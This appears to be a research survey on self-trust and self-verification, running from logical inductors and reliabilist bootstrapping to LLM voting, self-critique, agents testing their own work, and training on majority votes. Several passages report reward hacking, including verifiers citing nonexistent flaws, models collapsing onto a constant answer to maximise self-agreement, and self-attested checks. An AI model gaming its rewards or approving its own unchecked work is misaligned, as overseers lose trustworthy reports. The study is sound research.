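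Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, added to arithmetic a predicate for what an agent may assert. For cases where one agent delegates to another, Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first only has to decide whether to accept particular judgements. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its code. That restriction is a form of structural independence, and it limits how far the machine can improve itself.

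The obstacle also affects ordinary models of knowledge and belief. Many models in game theory and computer science assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which amounts to a reflection principle for every statement. Models of belief often assume that a rational agent never believes a contradiction, which is the agent's own consistency statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives a contradiction in the standard logics of both kinds once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski replaces proof with expected utility and sketches results for agents that choose actions this way.

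### The self-trust of logical inductors

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, recovered much of a reasoner's trust in itself by requiring high probability instead of proof. Their reasoner assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it each day, while a slow deductive process outside its control produces theorems.

The probabilities work like prices for shares in statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a simple program generates a series of theorems and the reasoner keeps pricing them well below a dollar. A trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying a share, waiting for the deductive process to prove the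 theorem, and collecting the dollar. A logical inductor's prices for such theorems must therefore approach one dollar, often long before the proofs arrive.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same group, explains why self-trust requires more than a match between a reasoner's current probability for a statement φ and the probability it expects to assign later. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 50 per cent while being certain that its later self will settle on 0 per cent if φ is true and 100 per cent if φ is false. Its expected later probability is also 50 per cent, yet it expects to end up exactly wrong. The error is the same as in the flipped table of answers from the previous section, and the consistency condition again fails to exclude it.

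The property they prove does exclude it. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that its later self will give φ a probability above *p*, it should already give φ at least *p*. In symbols, with 𝔼 for the expectation of the present self,

𝔼[𝟏(φ) · 𝟏(P_later(φ) > *p*)] ≳ *p* · 𝔼[𝟏(P_later(φ) > *p*)],

where 𝟏(…) equals 1 if the claim in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and any shortfall in the inequality shrinks to zero over time. In the perverse example, the left side is zero, because φ is never true when the later probability is high, while the right side is *p*/2.

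The formula needs one correction. Let χ be the sentence "my later probability for χ will be below *p*". If a reasoner learned that this probability will be above *p*, it would know that χ is false and should give it a probability near zero. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp test "above *p*" with one whose value rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. The reasoner then learns its later probability only approximately, and sentences like χ are no longer counterexamples.

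These results hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. The reasoner also depends on theorems supplied from outside. If the deductive process produces the theorems of *D*, the false but consistent system, the proofs about logical inductors still apply. Over time the reasoner becomes almost certain that PA contains a contradiction, and also almost certain that none will appear within any number of steps that it can compute. It trusts its future self just as a reasoner given true theorems would, and its false belief about PA never loses it money, since no proof in *D* will ever contradict it.

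### Coherent beliefs and the outside world

*Coherentism*, the view in epistemology closest to a pure consistency check, holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The *isolation objection* is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the world. For example, the contents of a carefully plotted novel are coherent, but that does not justify anyone in believing them.

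Laurence BonJour answered the objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He observed that some beliefs occur to people without inference, as when someone looks up and believes there is a red book on the desk. BonJour required an empirical system of beliefs to treat a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as reliable. New ones keep occurring, and any of them could make the system incoherent. If the system nevertheless stays coherent and stable for a long time, he argued, the most likely explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

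The requirement excludes the novel, which takes in nothing new, but it may not exclude the agent with the faulty ruler, who takes fresh measurements every day and finds that they always agree. BonJour could reply that the ruler is only one source, and that if the agent also paced out the road or timed a walk along it, the figures would soon conflict. This is a good reply, but it requires several sources that do not all err in the same way (how strongly their agreement supports a belief is a question for probability theory). It is also hard for the believer to tell from inside the system which beliefs arose spontaneously, because the belief that one did is just another belief in the system. BonJour later gave up coherentism.

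### The driver and her fuel gauge

Reliabilism is an attempt to define justification so that it depends on a belief's connection to the world. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses a version in which a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. The believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, calls knowledge acquired this way basic knowledge.

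Jonathan Vogel objected in 2000 that this makes it far too easy to confirm that a source is reliable. Titelbaum retells his example in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has no evidence about whether it does. On the first day it reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, notices that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable.

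Reliabilism seems to approve every step. Her beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is reliable, and her beliefs about the readings are justified because her eyesight is good. Combining the two and generalising from ten cases looks like ordinary reasoning. Yet she has obviously not tested the gauge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

A comparison with a real test shows what is missing. Suppose the gauge has five marks, and a broken gauge points to one of them at random each day. If Roxanne checked it against a dipstick, a broken gauge would match the dipstick ten times running with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Under her own procedure, it matches ten times out of ten with certainty, because the gauge supplies both sides of the comparison. A working gauge does the same, so her ten successes should not change her opinion at all. (Beddor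 (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues more generally that Bayesian tools can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems.)

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Titelbaum objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, which can support a claim but can never count against it. Barnett thinks Roxanne was already wrong to believe that the tank was full. He holds that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. Kallestrup also denies that she gained the knowledge she claims, and finds a general kind of circularity in her reasoning.

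Others try to keep the good cases of this reasoning. Weisberg had proposed rejecting it altogether, but Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that this goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Some reliabilists instead add a condition to their theory, that a person must have tested a method using their other methods. Roxanne doesn't meet this condition until she checks her fuel gauge another way, such as with a dipstick.

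### Sources that nothing else can check

If we keep demanding another method, at some point there are none left. William Alston discussed this problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Someone who wants to show that sense perception is reliable can list many occasions when they seemed to see something and it was really there. But perception is their only way of knowing it was there. Alston called this argument *epistemically circular* because one has to rely on perception to accept its premises. It is not circular in the usual sense, since its conclusion is not among its premises.

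He did not think this made the argument worthless. If perception is reliable, and people can be justified in trusting it without first proving that it is, then the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But he recognised that someone could use the same form of argument to confirm a crystal ball's past reports by consulting the crystal ball. The argument therefore cannot help anyone decide whether to trust perception or the crystal ball.

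Defenders of circular arguments reply that if circularity disqualifies a source of belief, it disqualifies all the basic ones and leaves nothing to trust. Every test of perception involves looking at something or listening to someone. People check their memories against diaries that they remember writing, and any defence of deduction has to use deduction.

This is a strong defence of trusting perception, but it gives little support for trusting the fuel gauge in the same way. Roxanne can check the gauge with a dipstick, so she does not need to use the gauge's own readings to show that it is reliable, and asking her to check it does not lead to general scepticism. Whether a source is basic also depends on who is assessing it. A reasoner has to use its own reasoning to assess that reasoning, whereas another person can usually compare its conclusions with something else.

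Perception is also better placed than the gauge because checking one sense against another can expose an error. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so people learn that either sight or touch is misleading. But this kind of check cannot reveal an error that all the senses share.

### When a self-assessment should overrule a conclusion

Roxanne judged her gauge favourably, but a reasoner can also judge its own argument to be defective. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that dropping the conclusion in response can make an agent worse at separating sound reasoning from defective reasoning, although it may seem safer than acting on a favourable verdict.

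In Agolli's example, an AI agent examines a software library and correctly infers that one of its functions has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, without finding any particular mistake. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, yet continues to believe its conclusion. It is *epistemically akratic*, meaning that it believes something while believing that its evidence does not justify the belief. A designer could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion that fails the agent's self-assessment.

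The best argument for the veto is practical. Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each drawn a warning, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores +1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. An agent that cannot tell them apart scores −800 if it keeps them all and 0 if it drops them all, so it should follow the warnings.

Now suppose that the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = +50. In general, if π is the share of sound conclusions, *v* the gain from keeping a sound one and *w* the loss from keeping an unsound one, following the signal beats dropping everything when the signal is more than

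(1 − π)*w* / (π*v*)

times as likely in sound cases as in unsound ones. Here the threshold is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely.

Suppose also that the self-assessment cannot use this signal and relies on a different cue, such as a rough check of the inference. It approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it otherwise. Agolli distributes the 1,000 cases as follows.

| Agent's signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
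|---|---|---|---|
| Present (keeps) | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present (keeps) | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent (drops) | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent (drops) | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto takes effect only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, so imposing the veto lowers the score from 50 to 37.

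That result is less paradoxical than it sounds. By the same count, the agent's signal is right in 950 cases, so the self-assessment is overruling a more accurate process. When two processes give yes-or-no answers on the same cases, the one that is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree. An accuracy of 92 per cent is therefore not enough to decide which process should prevail unless the other's accuracy is also known. For a veto, the relevant comparison is between their accuracies in the cases where it would apply.

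The objections are still useful because they show which conclusions to recheck. Agolli adds a second score for reporting conclusions to others, with the same gains and losses, and lets the agent verify a report for a deduction of 0.2. Under the best policy, the agent keeps all 140 conclusions, reports the 39 undisputed ones directly, and verifies the 101 disputed ones before reporting them. It scores 123.8 in total, compared with 100 for an agent that reports everything unchecked.

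Rewarding the agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not solve the problem. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned cases, each group containing 100 sound conclusions. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and the self-assessment rejects everything, but 95 of the 140 are sound in the first group and only 45 in the second. Because the pattern of conflict is identical, no rule based only on the conflict can distinguish the groups. Yet letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions lowers the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0.

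These figures are invented to show what is possible. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured whether a language model has an internal signal that tracks the soundness of its reasoning rather than the correctness of its answers. Nor has anyone shown that such a signal guides what a model keeps but is unavailable to its self-assessment after a credible warning.

An agent that keeps a conclusion against its own assessment would be bootstrapping if it reasoned that, since the conclusion is true and the warning counts against it, the warning must be misleading. It could dismiss every criticism this way. Agolli agrees that this would be illegitimate, because it defends a method by appealing to the outputs in dispute. But the agent could instead adjust its self-assessment using a record of how often the conclusions it kept after earlier warnings proved sound. In the example, the disputed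 conclusions were sound 57 times in 101, so the adjusted assessment would stop rejecting them. This is not bootstrapping, since the record comes from comparing the agent's choices with the facts. Roxanne could compile such a record by writing down the gauge reading before each dip of the tank. Someone has to find out the facts by other means for the earlier cases, but the record can then inform judgements about new cases of the same kind.

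## Language models checking their own answers

A language model can check its own answer in several ways without outside help. It can answer the question many more times, and the user can take the most frequent answer. It can criticise and revise its draft. Or it can judge the finished answer in a separate request, where its only task is to accept or reject it. Developers like these self-checks because they need no answer key and work on almost any question.

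### Voting among repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different reasoning and different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses this variation to choose an answer. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many lines of reasoning, compares only the final answers, and takes the most common one. On all four models in the paper, this method beat a single line of reasoning by a wide margin.

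Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with only 20 per cent of the samples can win if the other 80 per cent are all different. In one set of samples analysed in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the right answer was the most frequent on 45 per cent of problems but had a majority on only 20 per cent.

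When a model's errors concentrate on one answer, voting over many samples can be less accurate than taking a single sample. For example, a model might give the right answer 35 per cent of the time, a particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20 per cent. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the wrong answer's lead approaches ten percentage points. The vote is right about 13 per cent of the time with 100 independent samples and about 0.6 per cent of the time with 500. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the probability of a correct vote approaches zero with more samples.

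*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds how fast this happens. Score each sample +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the common wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The right answer can win only if the total is at least zero. For any number *t* above 1, *t* raised to the total is then at least 1, so the probability of this cannot exceed the average value of *t* raised to the total. For one sample, that average is 0.35*t* + 0.45/*t* + 0.20, which is smallest when *t* = √(0.45/0.35). For *N* independent samples the averages multiply, which gives

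P(the vote is right) ≤ (1 − (√0.45 − √0.35)²)ᴺ ≈ 0.9937ᴺ.

The bound is about 4 per cent at 500 samples and 0.2 per cent at 1,000. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same calculation would bound the chance that the wrong answer wins.

A rising average can hide this. Suppose a test has 70 problems where the model gives the right answer 55 per cent of the time, and 30 like the one above. A single sample scores 49 per cent on average. A vote over very many samples scores 70 per cent, because it gets the first 70 right and the other 30 wrong. The user sees a large improvement, although voting has removed the model's chance of a right answer on 30 problems.

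As with the flipped table of answers, the user can't tell from the votes alone which kind of problem they are looking at, and taking more samples only makes the estimate of the split more precise.

An external check that can recognise the right answer reverses the outcome, because at least one of 20 samples would almost always be right. The chance that all 20 are wrong is 0.65²⁰, or about 1 in 5,500. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the general point that picking the best of many samples benefits from any probability on the right answer, whereas a vote needs the right answer to be the most likely one.

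Weighting each vote by a quality score is a compromise between majority voting and picking the highest-scoring answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that this method can fail even with unlimited samples and accurate scores. For example, if each vote for a wrong answer has half the weight of a vote for the right one, but the wrong answer appears three times as often, the wrong answer wins.

### Criticising and revising a draft

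A model asked to review its answer might notice an error that it would repeat in a fresh attempt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with three successive prompts that asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one revision and 89.0 after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0 to 36.5. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent to 41.8.

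The wording of the request affected the results. When GPT-4-Turbo was asked to "verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5 to 91.0. Most models were tested on 200 questions per benchmark, so a change that small is a single question. The large falls are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when a revision affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

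Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters using the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. But each question has five options, and the model could revise twice. A model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its errors and reach 87.9 per cent. The answer key could therefore account for almost all of the gain, even if the model's criticism of its answers contributed nothing.

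Another reported gain from revision came from a poor initial prompt. In an earlier paper, a model had to write text containing a given set of concepts, and revision raised its score from 44 to 67. But the prompt asking for criticism contained instructions that the initial prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

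### Replacing the critic with a sound verifier

These results don't show whether the model failed at judging its answers or at improving them. To separate the two, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose solutions to four kinds of puzzle, then had either GPT-4 or a conventional program that checks solutions exactly decide whether to accept them.

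In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring means giving each point a colour so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld involves finding a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words disguised. The team used 100 instances of each puzzle and allowed up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage solved.

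| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Most frequent of 15 | Sound verifier, no feedback | Sound verifier, first error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 28 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 42 | 68 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

GPT-4's criticism of its own answers made them worse on three puzzles out of four. In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and accepted 25 of 382 incorrect ones. Its verdicts were 72 per cent accurate, whereas rejecting every solution would have scored 76 per cent. In the revision loop, GPT-4 therefore discarded most of its correct colourings and was left with later, worse ones when time ran out.

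On Blocksworld, the model's criticism of its own answers did help, and its false positive and false negative rates as a checker were both below 20%. The experiment is evidence that the usefulness of a model's checking depends on how accurate that checking is on the task at hand. It doesn't show that self-criticism must always fail.

When a sound verifier checked the answers, repeating the original request until an answer passed gave much of the benefit. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their figures only partly support this, since reporting the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 68 to 87.

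Voting had almost no effect here, but these puzzles are poorly suited to it. They have many correct solutions, and swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one. Correct answers are therefore spread out, just as wrong ones are, and the votes don't concentrate on any one solution.

### Agents that test their own work

All these models are now several generations old, and current systems can do more than reread their answers. A *terminal agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands to a computer, so it can test a program it has written by running it. In September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are when the agent chooses them, in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*

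They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. In each run, they found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded whether the agent's next checks exposed an error. They then rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and applied the benchmark's official test, which the agent had not seen. This let them compare the agent's verdict with whether the solution was correct before any repair. All figures in the table are percentages.

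| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

The agents checked their work in 99.5 per cent of cases without being told to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time. Passes were much less reliable. The checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and roughly 52 per cent of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with roughly 32 per cent of all solutions.

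GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, probably because the two models make different kinds of errors. A program that crashes is easier to catch than one that mishandles a rare case. The solutions GPT-5.5 approved were still more likely to be right, because fewer of its solutions were wrong. A verifier's detection rate therefore doesn't show how far to trust its approval unless one also knows how often the solutions are right.

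Continuing to work did help the agents, whose accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last. But Huang and colleagues tested unaided self-correction, whereas these agents received evidence from the computer that they did not control. In one example, an agent had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first version failed to compile, the proof assistant reported the line at fault, and the agent fixed it. The computer determines the result of such a check, but the agent decides what to test. If it runs its program on three easy inputs, it gets true results but may leave the important case untested.

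Luo and colleagues used language models to locate the first solution and classify the checks. In a comparison with 20 human-reviewed runs, each model got all the main labels right in 77 to 87 per cent of cases. The correctness figures came from the official tests, but some labelling errors will have carried over into the rates. All ten agents used the same simple interface, and a different one might change how often they check.

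A general instruction to review its work doesn't ensure that a model checks the evidence. Salas gave Phi-4, a small language model, a checklist that required it to name checkable evidence for each task in a plan. The model reviewed the plan, then accepted all six claims that tasks were complete, including one that lacked the required evidence. Salas wrote the scenario himself and ran it three times, so it only illustrates how this failure can happen.

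### Knowing which rules a check can settle

An agent that tests its own work must identify which conditions a test can settle. A program can check whether a firm sent a disclosure within three days, but deciding whether the disclosure was adequate requires judgement. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to sort 832 such conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need a judge. The conditions came from sources including European AI law, American financial guidance, and the rules of a working credit agent.

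Rhodes found that the models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a κ of at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On regulatory text, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Of 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama classified 145.

Users can't solve this by choosing the most cautious model, because caution varied with the material. GPT-4o called only 1 per cent of the matters of judgement in the regulatory material checkable, but 71 per cent of those in the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields. One forbids the agent from setting "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read that field, but the check is self-attested because the agent fills the field in.

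Rhodes also tested whether the consistency of a model's answers could distinguish checkable rules from matters of judgement. The system used a language model to extract the facts that each check needed, and Rhodes repeated every extraction five times. Across 20 conditions, the stability of the answers separated the two groups no better than chance. The answers were perfectly stable for 9 of the 13 checkable conditions and for 5 of the 7 that required judgement. For example, the model made the same judgement every time about whether an agent had given "restructuring advice".

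Rewording the question exposed errors that repeating it word for word would have missed. When a fixed template restated borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its classification 33 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for control cases. Whenever the classification changed, at least one of the two opposite answers had to be wrong.

The evidence has weak points. Language models assigned most of the "true" classifications on the regulatory text, and the figures for the credit agent rest on only 24 matters of judgement. However, the disagreement doesn't depend on an answer key, and it was similar on 53 rules that a person had sorted independently. Most of the models were old by October 2026. Rhodes added a newer reasoning model, which classified 92 per cent of the credit agent's matters of judgement as checkable, but one model isn't enough to show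 how current systems compare.

### Training a model to find flaws in proofs

The models discussed so far had no special training in judging their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge its own mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which often have no final number to compare with an answer key. They observed that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted invalid proofs. A model told to write and assess a proof in one go also tended to declare it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

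They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. They then trained a verifier to predict these scores. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's prediction.

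A verifier can get this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. The team therefore had experts also score the verifier's written criticisms, and used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the verifier's score. After the team added the meta-verifier's judgement to the reward, the average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself produced both figures.

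The proof-writing model learned from the trained verifier. Its reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and honest, accurate self-assessment at 0.24, so admitting a flaw earned a higher reward than denying it. The model could get the highest reward by finding and repairing the flaws before finishing.

People wrote the first labels, but not all of the later ones. As the proofs became harder to judge, the team had the verifier examine each one many times and the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if enough of the reported flaws were confirmed, and full marks if none were. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but they give no error rate. If the verifier consistently overlooked a proof's only flaw, the proof would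 receive full marks, and the next verifier would be trained to accept such proofs as correct.

The contest results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. For each problem, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed every check or the process reached its limit. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Some of the paper's other comparisons use its own verifier as the grader, so they are weaker evidence.

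All the solved problems passed the 64 examinations, and the model typically identified the real faults in the others. This is much better than GPT-4, which rejected nearly every correct colouring. However, only four of the 24 problems across three competitions lacked a full solution, which is too few to estimate how often a defective proof would pass.

Luo and colleagues also trained agents to check better. A weaker model attempted a task, then a stronger one took over to test and repair the result. The team trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part of the work. The best of their three trained models improved from 46.4 to 63.3 per cent on TerminalBench. The team kept an example only if the final result passed the task's official test, so an external check selected the training data here too.

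Another approach gives the model tools instead of more training. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, had a model break its solution into a sequence of claims and check each one, using programs for algebra, logic and exact calculation where necessary. The model reworked the solution from the first claim that failed. Across five sets of mathematical problems and four models, average accuracy was 63.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the best alternative they tested.

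One of their examples shows how checking the final answer can miss an error. A problem asks for all the real roots of an equation, and the model answers 2 and −1. Substituting each into the equation confirms that both are roots. But the model's solution includes the step *x*² = 4, and checking whether it found every solution of that step reveals that it missed −2.

Zou and colleagues prove that a solution is correct and complete if all its claims pass, provided that the claims cover everything the problem requires and each check is reliable. In the proof, the first claim follows from the problem, the next from the problem and the first claim, and so on. But the model chooses the claims and translates them into calculations, so an algebra program can correctly verify every claim on a list that omits one the problem requires.

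### Finding errors without an answer key

Consistency tests are most dependable for exposing errors. Fluri and colleagues applied the method that had found the chess program's errors to questions whose answers nobody knew. GPT-4 forecast sports records that improved and then got worse, which a record cannot do. In another test, an AI system recommended bail for a defendant only after the team added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. However, a forecaster that predicted steady but far too rapid improvement in records would pass the same tests, as would a system that refused bail to everyone.

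A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It compared several forecasters using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Forecasters' results on some of the consistency checks correlated strongly with their Brier scores. One of the checks with the strongest correlations covered conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives one event a 60 per cent chance, and a second event a 50 per cent chance if the first occurs, then to be consistent it must give a 30 per cent chance to both occurring.

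This makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters before the outcomes are known. It does not show that any one forecaster is accurate, since a correlation among existing systems may arise because more capable models are usually both more consistent and more accurate. The paper also cautions that accuracy depends partly on how recent a model's training data is, which is unrelated to its logic.

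One can calculate how much making forecasts consistent improves their accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and its opposite 30 per cent. Lowering both by ten points makes them consistent, at 80 and 20. The sum of the squared errors then falls from 0.10 to 0.08 if the event occurs, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it does not. This improvement in either case is an instance of a general result due to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. But the reduction of 0.02 is small compared with the 1.20 difference between being broadly right and broadly wrong, and only the outcome can show which the forecaster was.

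## Training a model on its own majority vote

Taking a vote among a model's answers doesn't change the model, but developers can also train it to agree with the vote. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an answer key or from running the code. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the search for rewards that need less human effort. They caution that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

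The version without an answer key repeats four steps:

1. The model answers each question in a batch many times, typically between 16 and 64.
2. For each question, the training program takes the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to every response that reaches this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. It subtracts the question's average reward from each response's reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

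*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses. Eighteen share a wrong answer, ten give the right one, and four give other wrong answers. Responses that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 18/32, or 0.5625. Subtracting that average leaves each of the eighteen with +0.4375 and each correct response with −0.5625. The update therefore favours the wrong answer, which will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. Scoring against an answer key would have given the correct responses +0.6875 and all the others −0.3125.

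As with voting at answer time, drawing more samples only makes the label more likely to be the model's most probable answer. If we consider each question on its own, training should therefore make that answer even more probable, whether or not it is correct.

### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning in 2025, which applies the four steps to the test questions themselves without revealing their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that it raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, a single response was right more often than the original model's vote over 64 responses, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its old majority answers.

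In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three collections of problems and tested it on other problems. At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. It matched training on true answers for two of the collections. On the hardest collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance achieved with true answers.

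Training on votes helps less on harder questions, because the majority is wrong more often. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report results for a smaller mathematical model. Its majority vote over 16 responses was correct on 65.0 per cent of MATH-500, about 49 per cent of problems from AMC, an American school competition, and 19.2 per cent of problems from AIME, the harder exam that follows it. After training on votes, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original vote on MATH-500, at 73.0 per cent, but less accurate on AIME, at 15.8 per cent.

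### Collapse into one answer

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues read the responses and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because a model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself. In the terms used earlier, the relations *R* require only agreement, and the set *S* of possible answers includes this false but consistent one. Training pushes the model towards it because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, whereas a vote at answer time does not. The check is also self-attested, since the model's own responses determine the label that the program compares them with.

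Labels from a fixed *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, were steadier. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every question before training began, then rewarded agreement with the stored results. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers, and a constant answer would match few labels because they differ from question to question. This gives the labels structural independence, but if the original model's majority was wrong on a question, the label stays wrong throughout training.

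Using the original model's votes as labels also has a drawback. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled a partly trained model's responses this way, the labels were almost as accurate as those from current votes (right on 33 per cent of questions instead of 35). But the update moved the model only 63 per cent as far in the direction of the true-label update as true labels would have, compared with 98 per cent for current votes.

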